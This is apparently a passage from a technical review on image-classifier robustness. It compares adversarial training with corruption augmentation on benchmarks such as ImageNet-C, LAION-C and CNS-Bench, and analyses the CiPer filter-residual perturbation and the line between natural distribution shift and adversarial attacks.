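Other researchers have asked whether the distribution of natural pictures, rather than the added noise, makes adversarial examples unavoidable. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness (2020)* discusses bounds that apply even to a classifier with no errors on clean pictures. These bounds depend on the classes being spread out enough in the space of pictures. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable (2023)* proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a small volume of that space.

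Robust classifiers seem possible for real pictures. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) estimated that the distribution of CIFAR-10 pictures would allow a classifier to withstand changes of up to 8/255 on more than 93% of them. They did not build such a classifier, and the network of Mądry and colleagues classified only 45.8% of pictures correctly under the strongest of the PGD attacks described earlier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that image classes occupy a smaller share of the space as resolution rises, which ought to help a classifier. But adversarial examples became easier to make, and the team leaves open whether the geometry of the data or the networks are the cause.

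### An exception on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small perturbations but does worse than an ordinary network in several kinds of noise. In Ford and colleagues' tests, its accuracy was 78.2% in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. When the noise turned pixels black with probability 0.2, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%. The adversarially trained network did better only when the test shifted the pixels slightly instead of changing their values (93.2% against 89.5%).

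The network appears to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. With a threshold at 0.5, for example, no change of up to 0.3 could turn a fully black pixel white. Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 has no such limit and would push about 5% of black pixels over the threshold. Thresholding makes the network highly nonlinear, so the linear formula fails. A defence can therefore work against perturbations limited by one measure of size without reducing errors in noise.

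### Noise, fog and compression

If errors in noise and adversarial examples have a common cause, training against one should also reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that it did, though the benefit did not extend to every corruption. Training an Inception-v3 network on ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.4 raised its average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 45.0% to 52.6%.

This average covers only 11 of the 15 corruptions. The researchers left out Gaussian noise because the network had trained on it, and they could not generate motion blur, snow and frost because of software problems. Accuracy rose by more than 28 points each on shot noise and impulse noise, which together account for about two-thirds of the total gain. Average accuracy on the other nine corruptions rose by only 3 points, and among these, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0%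 under reduced contrast.

The CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark shows the same pattern more clearly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 | 74.2 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
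| Fog, most severe | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |

Under the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 30 points, and training with noise left accuracy not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Training with stronger noise (σ = 0.4) lowered even the overall average to 74.7%. A network that has learned to ignore random noise may also ignore the faint differences that remain in a foggy picture, although the experiments don't test this explanation.

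Even resistance to noise can depend on small details of the noise. The Inception-v3 network trained with noise lost most of its apparent resistance when the noisy pictures were compressed. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, it got 57% of pictures right when the researchers added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the benchmark's published JPEG files. The compressed and uncompressed pictures look almost identical to people, but compression changed the network's label for one of them from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine". Averaged over all five severities of Gaussian noise, compression lowered this network's accuracy by 27 percentage points and the ordinary network's by only 4.

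Ford and colleagues nevertheless recommend measuring accuracy in noise as a quick check on proposed defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences, including total variation minimisation, pixel deflection and JPEG compression, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these methods make errors harder for gradient-based attacks to find, but the errors remain. However, the check can miss a real gain against small perturbations, as it did with the MNIST network.

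### Why the theorem doesn't cover filter residuals

CiPer's success does not support the same inference about nearby errors, because the attack makes only one perturbation per picture. In the theorem, μ is the share of random perturbations of a single picture that cause an error. CiPer's accuracy losses are measured over a whole test set, so VGG-16's loss of 23% of its correct answers on CIFAR-10 does not give a value of μ for any picture.

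A successful CiPer perturbation with a PSNR of 30 dB has a length of 1.75 on a CIFAR-10 picture, so it shows only that there is an error within that distance. If Gaussian noise of the same strength caused errors in 20% of the noisy copies, a flat boundary would be 0.027 away, 66 times closer. Random noise gives the tighter estimate because its length is spread over 3,072 directions, and the small part that points towards the boundary can still be enough to cross it. A filter residual could succeed by pointing more directly towards the boundary, so its success needn't imply that a much shorter perturbation exists.

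Choosing φ at random doesn't solve this problem, because the perturbation still varies along only one line. Prescott and colleagues extended the isoperimetric inequality to Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. For ordinary L2 distance, the bound has the same form, except that σ is the standard deviation in the strongest direction. If nearly all the variation lies along the residual, with a standard deviation of 1.75, then at an error rate of 1% the bound only guarantees an error within a distance of about 4.1 from a typical perturbed picture, which is more than twice the typical length of the perturbation.

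The extended theorem is more useful if an experimenter multiplies every value of φN by its own random Gaussian number and adds very faint noise wherever the residual is zero. In the row of six pixels, the largest value of φN was 0.1, so an error rate of 1% would again imply that half the altered copies lie within about 0.23 of an error. But this destroys the regular pattern of light and dark along edges. The experiment would then measure the effect of noise concentrated at edges, which is a different perturbation from CiPer, though a good control for it.

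Fawzi and colleagues' subspace result better fits an attacker who can combine several filters. If six residuals pointed in random directions, their best mixture would need to be about √(3,072/6), or 23, times as long as the shortest successful perturbation, compared with 55 times for a single random direction. Finding that mixture requires information from the classifier. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated such a search by building a perturbation entirely from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which changed the network's label but was too faint to see.

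The corruption results are also direct evidence that resistance to noise need not extend to filter residuals. CiPer-S produces Gaussian blur when it uses a Gaussian filter and φ = 1. Training with noise raised accuracy on shot noise by 32 points but slightly lowered it on Gaussian blur. Similarly, loss of contrast pulls every pixel towards the image's mean, as CiPer-S would with an averaging filter as wide as the whole image. The network trained with noise did far worse on this corruption than the ordinary network.

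## Does training against one kind of error protect against the other?

Adversarial training means attacking a classifier while it learns and teaching it the right label for each attacked picture. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, write its goal as a problem with two levels:

minimise over θ: the average of [the largest L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ in Δ]

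Here θ are the network's parameters, L is the loss, and Δ is the set of all perturbations within the attacker's limit. Each training step finds a perturbation that raises the loss, usually with FGSM or PGD, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image. With a single-step attack, training takes about twice as long as usual.

Corruption augmentation uses chance instead of a search. The program adds random noise to the training pictures, or blurs or distorts them, and keeps the labels:

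minimise over θ: the average of L(c(x), y; θ)

where c is a randomly drawn corruption. The first method prepares a network for the worst perturbation in a small region, and the second for typical ones that may be much larger.

Ford and colleagues found that each method helped with both kinds of error, except under corruptions such as fog and low contrast. Other researchers have concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent, or that adversarial training makes a network worse at handling corruptions.

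### Weak attacks make better training for corruptions

Results disagree partly because the attacks used in training differ in strength. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, the small-picture version of ImageNet-C. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 74.6% on the corrupted pictures. Adversarial training with a limit of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual limit of 8/255 gave 73.8%. Stronger attacks in training also lower accuracy on clean pictures, and beyond some point this loss outweighs the benefit.

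Earlier studies had mostly tested published networks trained to withstand strong attacks, so they may have missed the benefit of training against weak ones. Training at 8/255 can still help. The adversarially trained network in Ford and colleagues' tests gained 4.6 points on CIFAR-10-C, which Kireev and colleagues attribute to differences in architecture and training settings.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of several training methods, each at the strength that performed best on corrupted images. ImageNet-100 contains every tenth ImageNet class, with images of 224 by 224 pixels. AugMix trains on mixtures of several altered copies of a picture, and its consistency penalty discourages the network from giving different answers for different copies.

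| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity limit | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, L2 limit | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| Gaussian noise in every picture | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian noise in half the pictures | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
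| AugMix | 95.0 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 52.3 |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |

Adversarial training gained eight or nine points on the small images but less than one point on the larger ones. Training with noise has an unfair advantage because the test includes Gaussian noise and similar corruptions.

Adding noise to only half the training pictures worked much better than adding it to all of them. Kireev and colleagues explain this with a network trained only on noise of σ = 0.05. Its loss was lowest at almost exactly that noise level and higher on clean pictures. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, such noise almost always has a length close to 2.8, so training included almost no pictures closer to the original. Mixing in clean pictures solved most of the problem.

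The attacks used in training had an L2 norm of about 0.1 (a PSNR of about 55 dB), while the test corruptions were at least ten times as large. Weak adversarial training can therefore protect against random changes far larger than those used in training, but it does not protect against attacks much larger than the training limit. As a result, the network that best resists corruptions is different from the one that best resists attacks, even when both are adversarially trained.

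### The choice of score can reverse the result

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, report that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did better than an ordinary network on one measure of corruption robustness and worse on another. Its average accuracy on corrupted images was 81%, compared with 77% for the ordinary network, but its mean corruption error was 108, which is worse than the ordinary network's 100. This version of mean corruption error uses the ordinary network as the baseline instead of AlexNet.

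On glass blur, for example, adversarial training reduced the error rate from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46. On brightness changes, it raised the error rate from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.55. Average accuracy over these two corruptions rises by almost 8 points, but the average ratio is 1.5, equivalent to 50% more errors. Because the mean corruption error averages these ratios, it gives a lot of weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. Adversarial training raises the error rate on those because it lowers clean accuracy.

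The benefit was clearer for medical images. For *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks on five image collections, all reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The accuracies below are averaged over the classes so that common diagnoses do not dominate.

| Collection | Ordinary, clean | Adversarial, clean | Ordinary, corrupted | Adversarial, corrupted |
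|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training also improved accuracy on corrupted images in two of the other three datasets, but not on the pneumonia chest X-rays. Under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the ordinary networks had at most 0.04% accuracy, while the adversarially trained ones had 57% to 74%.

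Mouton and colleagues attribute these differences to nonrobust features, patterns that predict the label in ordinary pictures but can be reversed by a tiny perturbation. To test whether such patterns are useful, they attacked each training picture until a network gave it a randomly chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the attacked pictures with those wrong labels. A specialist would have thought almost every picture was mislabelled. The new network still classified 59% of untouched PathMNIST pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so it must have learned from the faint changes.

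They did not try corruption augmentation, which takes less compute and might have worked as well. The large gains were also on images the size of CIFAR-10's, so it is unclear whether adversarial training would help as much with full-size scans.

### Training on natural changes

Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, found the opposite effect on five image datasets covering animals, birds, cars and everyday objects. They fine-tuned ResNet-152, a very deep convolutional network, and compared adversarial training with training on six natural changes: Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, reduced colour saturation, a dark circle covering part of the picture, and two geometric distortions called elastic and wave. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted every kind of change until it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10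 points.

Adversarial training helped against attacks but lowered accuracy on naturally changed images. It also lowered accuracy on clean images for every dataset except CIFAR-10. Training on images with elastic distortion, wave distortion or occlusion improved accuracy on both naturally changed and attacked images without lowering it on clean ones.

The attack was too weak for excessive strength to explain why this result differs from that of Kireev and colleagues. It lowered accuracy by only 10 points, whereas standard attacks leave an ordinary network with almost no correct answers. The type of change may matter more, because four of the six changes are neither noise nor blur. Several of the datasets also require the network to tell apart similar birds or cars. If adversarial training discourages the use of fine detail, it could harm accuracy more on those datasets than on CIFAR-10, which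 has ten broad classes.

*Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2021), a follow-up, shows how weak the attack was. It gives the mean squared change needed to lower CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 10 points. The values must be on the 0–255 scale, because some are far too large for a 0–1 scale. The last column converts them to PSNR.

| Change | Mean squared change | PSNR |
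|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.02 | 65 dB |
| Gaussian noise | 11.79 | 37 dB |
| Gaussian blur | 18.2 | 36 dB |
| Elastic distortion | 54.31 | 31 dB |
| Covered area | 199.73 | 25 dB |
| Colour saturation | 269.71 | 24 dB |
| Wave distortion | 602.61 | 20 dB |

The attack typically changed pixels by 0.14 steps, so saving the picture with whole-number pixel values would remove most or all of it. Training on natural changes may protect against attacks this faint without helping much against attacks at the usual limit of 8 steps.

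The table also contains evidence about CiPer, because CiPer-S can produce Gaussian blur. Blur needed about 1.5 times the mean squared change of Gaussian noise to do the same damage, so at equal PSNR it would have harmed this network less than noise. The result comes from only one network, and Gulshad and Smeulders varied the strength of the changes from picture to picture, but it adds to the doubt that a filter residual does more harm than random noise of the same size.

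### Backgrounds and other misleading cues

Adversarial training can also make a network rely more on parts of a picture that don't determine its label. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) distinguishes core features, which determine the label, from spurious features, which only occur alongside it in the training data. In a photograph of a duck, the beak is a core feature and the water is a spurious one.

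In tests of 20 adversarially trained ResNets, which differed in depth, type of attack and attack strength, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell roughly in proportion to clean accuracy, so adversarial training neither helped nor hurt beyond its usual reduction in accuracy. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings, accuracy fell further than the loss on clean images would predict.

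Moayeri and colleagues then measured the effect of the background directly by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. When the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own class, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its correct answers, and a ResNet-50 trained against strong L2 attacks lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten networks trained with an L2 limit depended more on the background than ordinary networks did, but only five of the ten trained with an L-infinity limit did.

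A simple linear model shows why the type of limit on the attacker matters. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in the training data, so a model can use either or both. An attacker with an L2 limit of ε can move the output by up to ε times the L2 norm of the model's weights. If the model puts a weight of 1 on the core feature alone, the attacker can move the output by ε. If it puts 0.5 on each feature, the norm falls to about 0.71, and the attacker can move the output by only 0.71ε because the perturbation has to be spread over both features.

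Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so the effect on the output depends on the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 in both cases, so using the spurious feature doesn't make the model more robust. But if the spurious feature varies three times as much as the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on it alone is enough. The attacker can then move the output by only ε/3, so relying on the spurious feature does make the model more robust to this attack.

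Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect reverses. They analyse a classifier with one core and one spurious feature, both with Gaussian noise. For a picture whose two features agree, the accuracy is

Φ[(m₁ + τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)]

and for a picture whose features disagree, the plus sign in the numerator becomes a minus. Here m₁ and m₂ measure how well the core and spurious features separate the classes, and τ is the relative weight on the spurious feature.

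If m₁ = m₂ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the classifier is right on 91% of pictures whose features agree and 67% of those whose features disagree. When the features agree in 95% of the training data, its accuracy on that data is 90%, compared with 84% for a classifier that doesn't use the spurious feature, so training favours using that feature. On test data in which the features agree only half the time, its accuracy falls to 79%, while the other classifier's stays at 84%.

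Wang and colleagues test how attacks change τ by training one classifier on clean data, using it to compute perturbations, and training a second classifier on the perturbed data. L-infinity perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature when its link to the label was only moderately strong, and also when the link was very strong but the core feature was easier to learn. The experiments use artificial Gaussian data and concern spurious features, so they don't settle how adversarial training affects robustness to noise or blur.

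### Broad shapes and fine detail

Yin and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results on corruptions. Any picture is a sum of waves, which look like regular stripes of different widths and directions. Wide stripes (low frequencies) make up the broad areas of light and dark, and narrow stripes (high frequencies) make up the fine detail. Natural pictures have most of their strength in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so relative to the picture it changes the fine detail most. Blur also mainly affects fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low frequencies.

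One hypothesis is that training with noise, or against attacks, makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad shapes. If so, the network should become more accurate on images with noise or blur and less accurate on images with fog or changed contrast.

They tested this by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures, always with the same L2 norm. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Both kinds of training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest ones. When they instead added random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

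They also placed fixed filters in front of the network. A low-pass filter removes narrow stripes, and a high-pass filter removes wide ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities. The last column shows AutoAugment, which trains on a learned mixture of image changes. The researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test contains them.

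| Pictures | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 78.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 64.5 | 88.4 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 62.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 94.6 |
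| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 95.3 |

The low-pass filter alone reproduced the pattern, improving results on noise and blur and worsening them on fog and contrast. With the high-pass filter, the network lost far more accuracy on noise and blur than on fog. These results support the hypothesis because the filters change nothing about the network's training except which frequencies it can use.

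AutoAugment improved accuracy on fog and contrast as well as on noise and blur, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But Kireev and colleagues found that accuracy on fog and contrast fell with all the simple methods they compared, including weak adversarial training.

The hypothesis fails in one direct test. Yin and colleagues built random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. In the most severe fog, the network's accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for an ordinary network. In the lightest fog, it did about five percentage points worse. The training made the network more resistant to low-frequency waves but did not help with fog. The researchers suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not the low frequencies, which hold most of the information in a picture.

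Frequency doesn't separate attacks from corruptions either. Perturbations that PGD computed for an ordinary network were spread over all frequencies, while those for an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency. A defence that removes fine detail therefore still leaves the attacker many lower-frequency perturbations to use. Adding certain single waves with an L2 norm of 24 to ImageNet images lowered accuracy below 10%, although the objects remained recognisable. The PSNR is between 19 and 24 dB, depending on whether the norm covers one colour channel or all three. Like the drawn circles, these waves are regular patterns that work without queries, but an attacker must first find out which waves are effective.

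### What this predicts for CiPer

With a smoothing filter, CiPer multiplies the strength of each wave by a factor that depends on its frequency. If the filter multiplies a wave by h, CiPer-P multiplies it by 1 + φ(1 − h) and CiPer-S by 1 − φ(1 − h). For a three-pixel mean and a wave that repeats every w pixels,

h = [1 + 2cos(2π/w)] / 3

The table shows the results for φ = 0.5, before clipping.

| Stripes repeat every | Mean filter, h | CiPer-P | CiPer-S |
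|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | −0.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 pixels | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 8 pixels | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 16 pixels | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

CiPer-P and CiPer-S both leave broad shapes almost unchanged. If the frequency explanation is right, networks trained with noise or against attacks should lose less accuracy than ordinary networks under both, and a network whose inputs pass through a high-pass filter should lose more.

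The blur results give some support to the prediction for CiPer-S. Gaussian blur lowered accuracy by 24 points for the ordinary network, 15 for the noise-trained one and 5 for the adversarially trained one. However, the noise-trained network in Ford and colleagues' experiments did slightly worse on Gaussian blur than an ordinary one, so training with noise may not help reliably.

For CiPer-P, this remains a prediction, because none of the standard corruptions sharpens a picture and Yin and colleagues did not test sharpening. A network that ignores fine detail should be less affected when that detail becomes stronger, but it might treat the light and dark lines that sharpening adds along edges as part of the object.

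The account doesn't explain why CiPer-S usually does more harm than CiPer-P, because the two forms change every frequency by the same amount.

The prediction also depends on the filter. With the literal Laplace formula, CiPer-S darkens flat areas, which reduces the contrast between them. This is a low-frequency change similar to the contrast corruption, on which the noise-trained network was 25 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Training with noise could therefore help against one version of CiPer but make another more harmful.

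AutoAugment may be a better defence against both forms. One of its usual operations adjusts sharpness by blending an image with a smoothed copy or moving it further away from that copy, as CiPer does with a smoothing filter, so the training images may already include some similar to CiPer's.

### How well current classifiers handle corruptions

Accuracy on the standard corruptions has improved a good deal since 2019. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for ImageNet-C and proposes a method to improve them. The method keeps the half of a layer's units whose output changes least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the other half's weights with flipped or transposed copies of the weights it kept. The last column of the table gives the mean corruption error with this method, where lower is better and AlexNet scores 100.

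| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error | With the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.7% | 76.7 | 72.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 68.1 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7% | 66.5 | 61.5 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 84.0% | 53.6 | 50.7 |

Modern training, with stronger augmentation and better optimisation, lowered ResNet-50's score by 10 points without changing its architecture. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, scored another 13 points lower. The new method improved the score by a further three to five points but lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

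Yang and colleagues warn that findings about adversarial features may not apply to corruptions, because fog or blur changes the structure of the whole image. In a trained ResNet-18, they found that stable units were rarer in deeper layers under both Gaussian noise and fog.

Models trained on pictures from the web have already seen blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a good score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has seen such pictures before. They easily found examples of the standard corruptions in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures. In a neural network's feature space, LAION was also closer to ImageNet-C (a distance of about 40) than to their own test (about 70).

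That test, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers parts of it with stickers. The others use vertical line segments, shifted strips, geometric shapes, and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The task has 16 broad classes, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested 58 classifiers. As severity increased, average accuracy stayed close to or above 60% on ImageNet-C but fell much more steeply on LAION-C. One large vision transformer, trained first to match web pictures with captions and then on ImageNet, classified 99.8% of clean pictures correctly but only 24.6% of those with stickers and 45.2% of the mosaics. It still classified 88.2% of the checkerboard pictures correctly.

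The researchers then trained this model on the six distortions themselves, which raised its accuracy to 67.4% on stickers and 80.6% on mosaics, and its average over all six from 57% to 88%. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The distorted pictures therefore still contained enough information to classify them, and corruption augmentation worked well when training and test distortions were the same.

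Nineteen people took the same test under laboratory conditions. The best classifiers roughly matched the best person on mosaics, shifted strips and vertical lines, and did much better on the other three distortions. People beat every model on the most severe vertical lines. The classifiers' mistakes differed from people's, which suggests that classifiers and people relied on different cues.

Li and colleagues found that LAION-C is also difficult for general vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models date from 2024, so these results don't show how the multimodal models of 2026 would perform.

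*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tests more realistic changes. It uses an image generator to apply 14 changes of weather or style to pictures of ImageNet objects, each at five levels. For example, light snow can increase gradually until it almost buries the object, and the tester can record the level at which a classifier first fails.

The ranking of more than 40 classifiers depended on the type and strength of the change to the image, so one average score can hide important differences. Visual state-space models, which process a picture as a sequence, were more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. Pretraining without labels helped more than pretraining with labels on a larger dataset.

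Generated pictures introduce errors of their own. ResNet-50 classified only 74% of them correctly even before any weather or style change. Dünkel and colleagues use an automatic filter to remove pictures that no longer show the intended object. In a hand-labelled sample, the filter removed 88% of these pictures but also 12% of the valid ones.

Scale and web data have thus narrowed the gap for corruptions, especially those common on the web. The comparison with people on LAION-C suggests that the improvement extends to some unfamiliar distortions. There is much less reason to think the gap has narrowed for attacks. LAION-C and CNS-Bench do not include optimised attacks, and the medical networks that failed almost completely under AutoAttack were small and had no web pretraining.

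Improving a classifier's accuracy on corrupted images may not protect it much against attacks either. If the decision boundary is flat, the distance from an image to the nearest error grows only slowly as the error rate under noise falls.

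## Where is the line between natural shift and adversarial vulnerability?

Researchers use five criteria to separate natural distribution shift from an attack: whether anyone meant to cause the error, whether the image could have arisen without an attacker, whether the change depends on the classifier, whether the score is an average or a worst case, and whether the change is too small to see. For many images, the criteria agree. For example, a road photographed in fog is natural by all five, and a PGD perturbation with a limit of 8/255 is adversarial by all five. The criteria conflict for several cases in the table, including CiPer.

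| Test pictures | Meant to cause errors? | Could arise without an attacker? | Depend on the classifier? | Score | Change too small to see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs taken in fog | No | Yes | No | Average | No |
| Ordinary camera noise | No | Yes | No | Average | Often |
| ImageNet-C | No | Similar ones could | No | Average | Mostly no |
| ImageNet-A | Yes | Yes | Yes, through selection | Average | No change made |
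| CiPer, fixed settings | Yes | Similar ones could | No | Average | Depends on φ |
| CiPer, φ raised until the label changes | Yes | Similar ones could | Yes | Worst of those tried | Depends on φ |
| PGD | Yes | Hardly ever | Yes | Approximate worst case | Usually |

People usually distinguish an attack from a natural shift by intent, but intent isn't visible in the image. A photographer who misses the focus and an attacker who runs CiPer-S with a Gaussian filter can produce almost the same image, and the classifier will process both the same way. Intent does affect how often the classifier receives such images, because an attacker who finds one that fools it can send it again.

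Natural origin is a matter of probability, since a camera could in principle produce any array of pixel values. It is also an awkward criterion for optimised blur, shadows and raindrops, which look accidental even though the attacker searched for the most harmful ones.

The size of a change does not separate the two any better. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that people barely notice when a picture moves sideways by one pixel, although the change is large under the usual norms. In the row of six pixels used earlier, such a move changes one value by 0.6, which gives a PSNR of 12.2 dB. The mean squared change is 18 times that of CiPer at φ = 0.5 with the average filter.

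The most useful criterion for interpreting a test result is whether the test pictures depend on the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues argue that any procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model defines a distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. An attack that adapts to the model has no fixed distribution, because retraining the model would change the pictures. This suggests that a test measures corruption robustness if retraining the classifier would leave the test pictures unchanged.

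Even this criterion is a matter of degree. One attack, which drew circles over photographs, never queried the target while altering a picture, but its pattern had been tuned in advance on the same ten networks it targeted.

### Three ways to run CiPer

CiPer is a corruption test if an experimenter fixes the filter, the sign and φ before looking at any classifier, even though Agarwal and colleagues designed it as an attack. Every network then receives the same altered images, and the result is an average accuracy. One could add CiPer to a benchmark like ImageNet-C as a new kind of blur or sharpening, with five values of φ as the five levels of severity.

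An attacker who raises φ until the label changes is running a query-based attack. Each network then receives its own set of pictures, and a network whose label survives the early steps gets more heavily altered ones. The success rate is a worst-case score over only the few values of φ that the attacker tries. Neighbouring values give nearly identical pictures, so the search may succeed on few pictures where the largest φ alone would fail.

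Reporting the worst filter for each network falls between testing natural shift and testing adversarial vulnerability. The experimenter uses the classifier's results to choose the filter, but applies the same filter to every image in the test set. The scores are hard to compare across networks, because one may come from a median filter and another from a Laplace filter.

### What selection adds

Seven filters and two signs give 14 variants. Suppose that each variant makes a classifier wrong on 10% of the pictures it had classified correctly, and that the errors are independent. The probability that a picture survives all 14 is 0.9¹⁴, or 0.23, so at least one variant succeeds on

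1 − 0.9¹⁴ = 77%

of the pictures. An attacker who can try them all therefore has a success rate almost eight times that of any single variant, although none of the variants has become stronger.

Choosing one filter for the whole network has a far smaller effect. If all 14 variants have a true error rate of 10%, the highest measured error rate would, by chance alone, be about 10.5% on average with 10,000 test pictures and about 15% with 100. An experimenter can remove this bias by choosing the filter on half of the pictures and reporting its error rate on the other half. Any remaining advantage would reflect a real weakness of that network to that filter.

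The 77% depends heavily on the assumption that the variants fail independently. Some pictures are so close to the decision boundary that almost any change causes a misclassification, while others are classified correctly under nearly any change. If each variant fools the classifier on 82% of a difficult tenth of the pictures and on 2% of the rest, the average error rate per variant is still 10%. Trying all 14 would then fool it on practically all of the difficult pictures and 25% of the others, or 32% overall. If every variant failed on exactly the same pictures, the combined rate would stay at 10%.

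Agarwal and colleagues report identical results for the average and integral filters, which suggests that there are only 12 distinct variants. Counting the duplicates once also lowers the independent rate, to 72%.

Errors can also overlap less than chance would predict. A picture misclassified under CiPer-P, for instance, may be classified correctly under CiPer-S. Ten variants with 10% error rates and no errors in common would together cause an error on every picture. Fourteen average error rates of 10% are therefore compatible with a combined success rate anywhere from 10% to 100%. Only results for individual pictures can narrow this range.

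Random changes also become more effective with repetition. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line in a random direction across MNIST digits and repeated this until Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network made an error, which took a median of six queries. If every line were equally likely to succeed on every digit, each would have an 11% to 13% chance. In a corruption test with one random line per digit, the network would then classify most digits correctly, but an attacker allowed a few tries would usually succeed.

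### Photographs chosen because a classifier failed

A selection effect can arise without any change to a picture. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. They used 200 ImageNet classes different enough that confusing one with another is a serious mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle.

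Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers deleted the photograph if any crop got the right label, or if either network gave the right class a confidence above 15%. To keep the errors varied, they made a shortlist that included each confusion between two classes at most 15 times. Finally, they picked clear photographs by hand.

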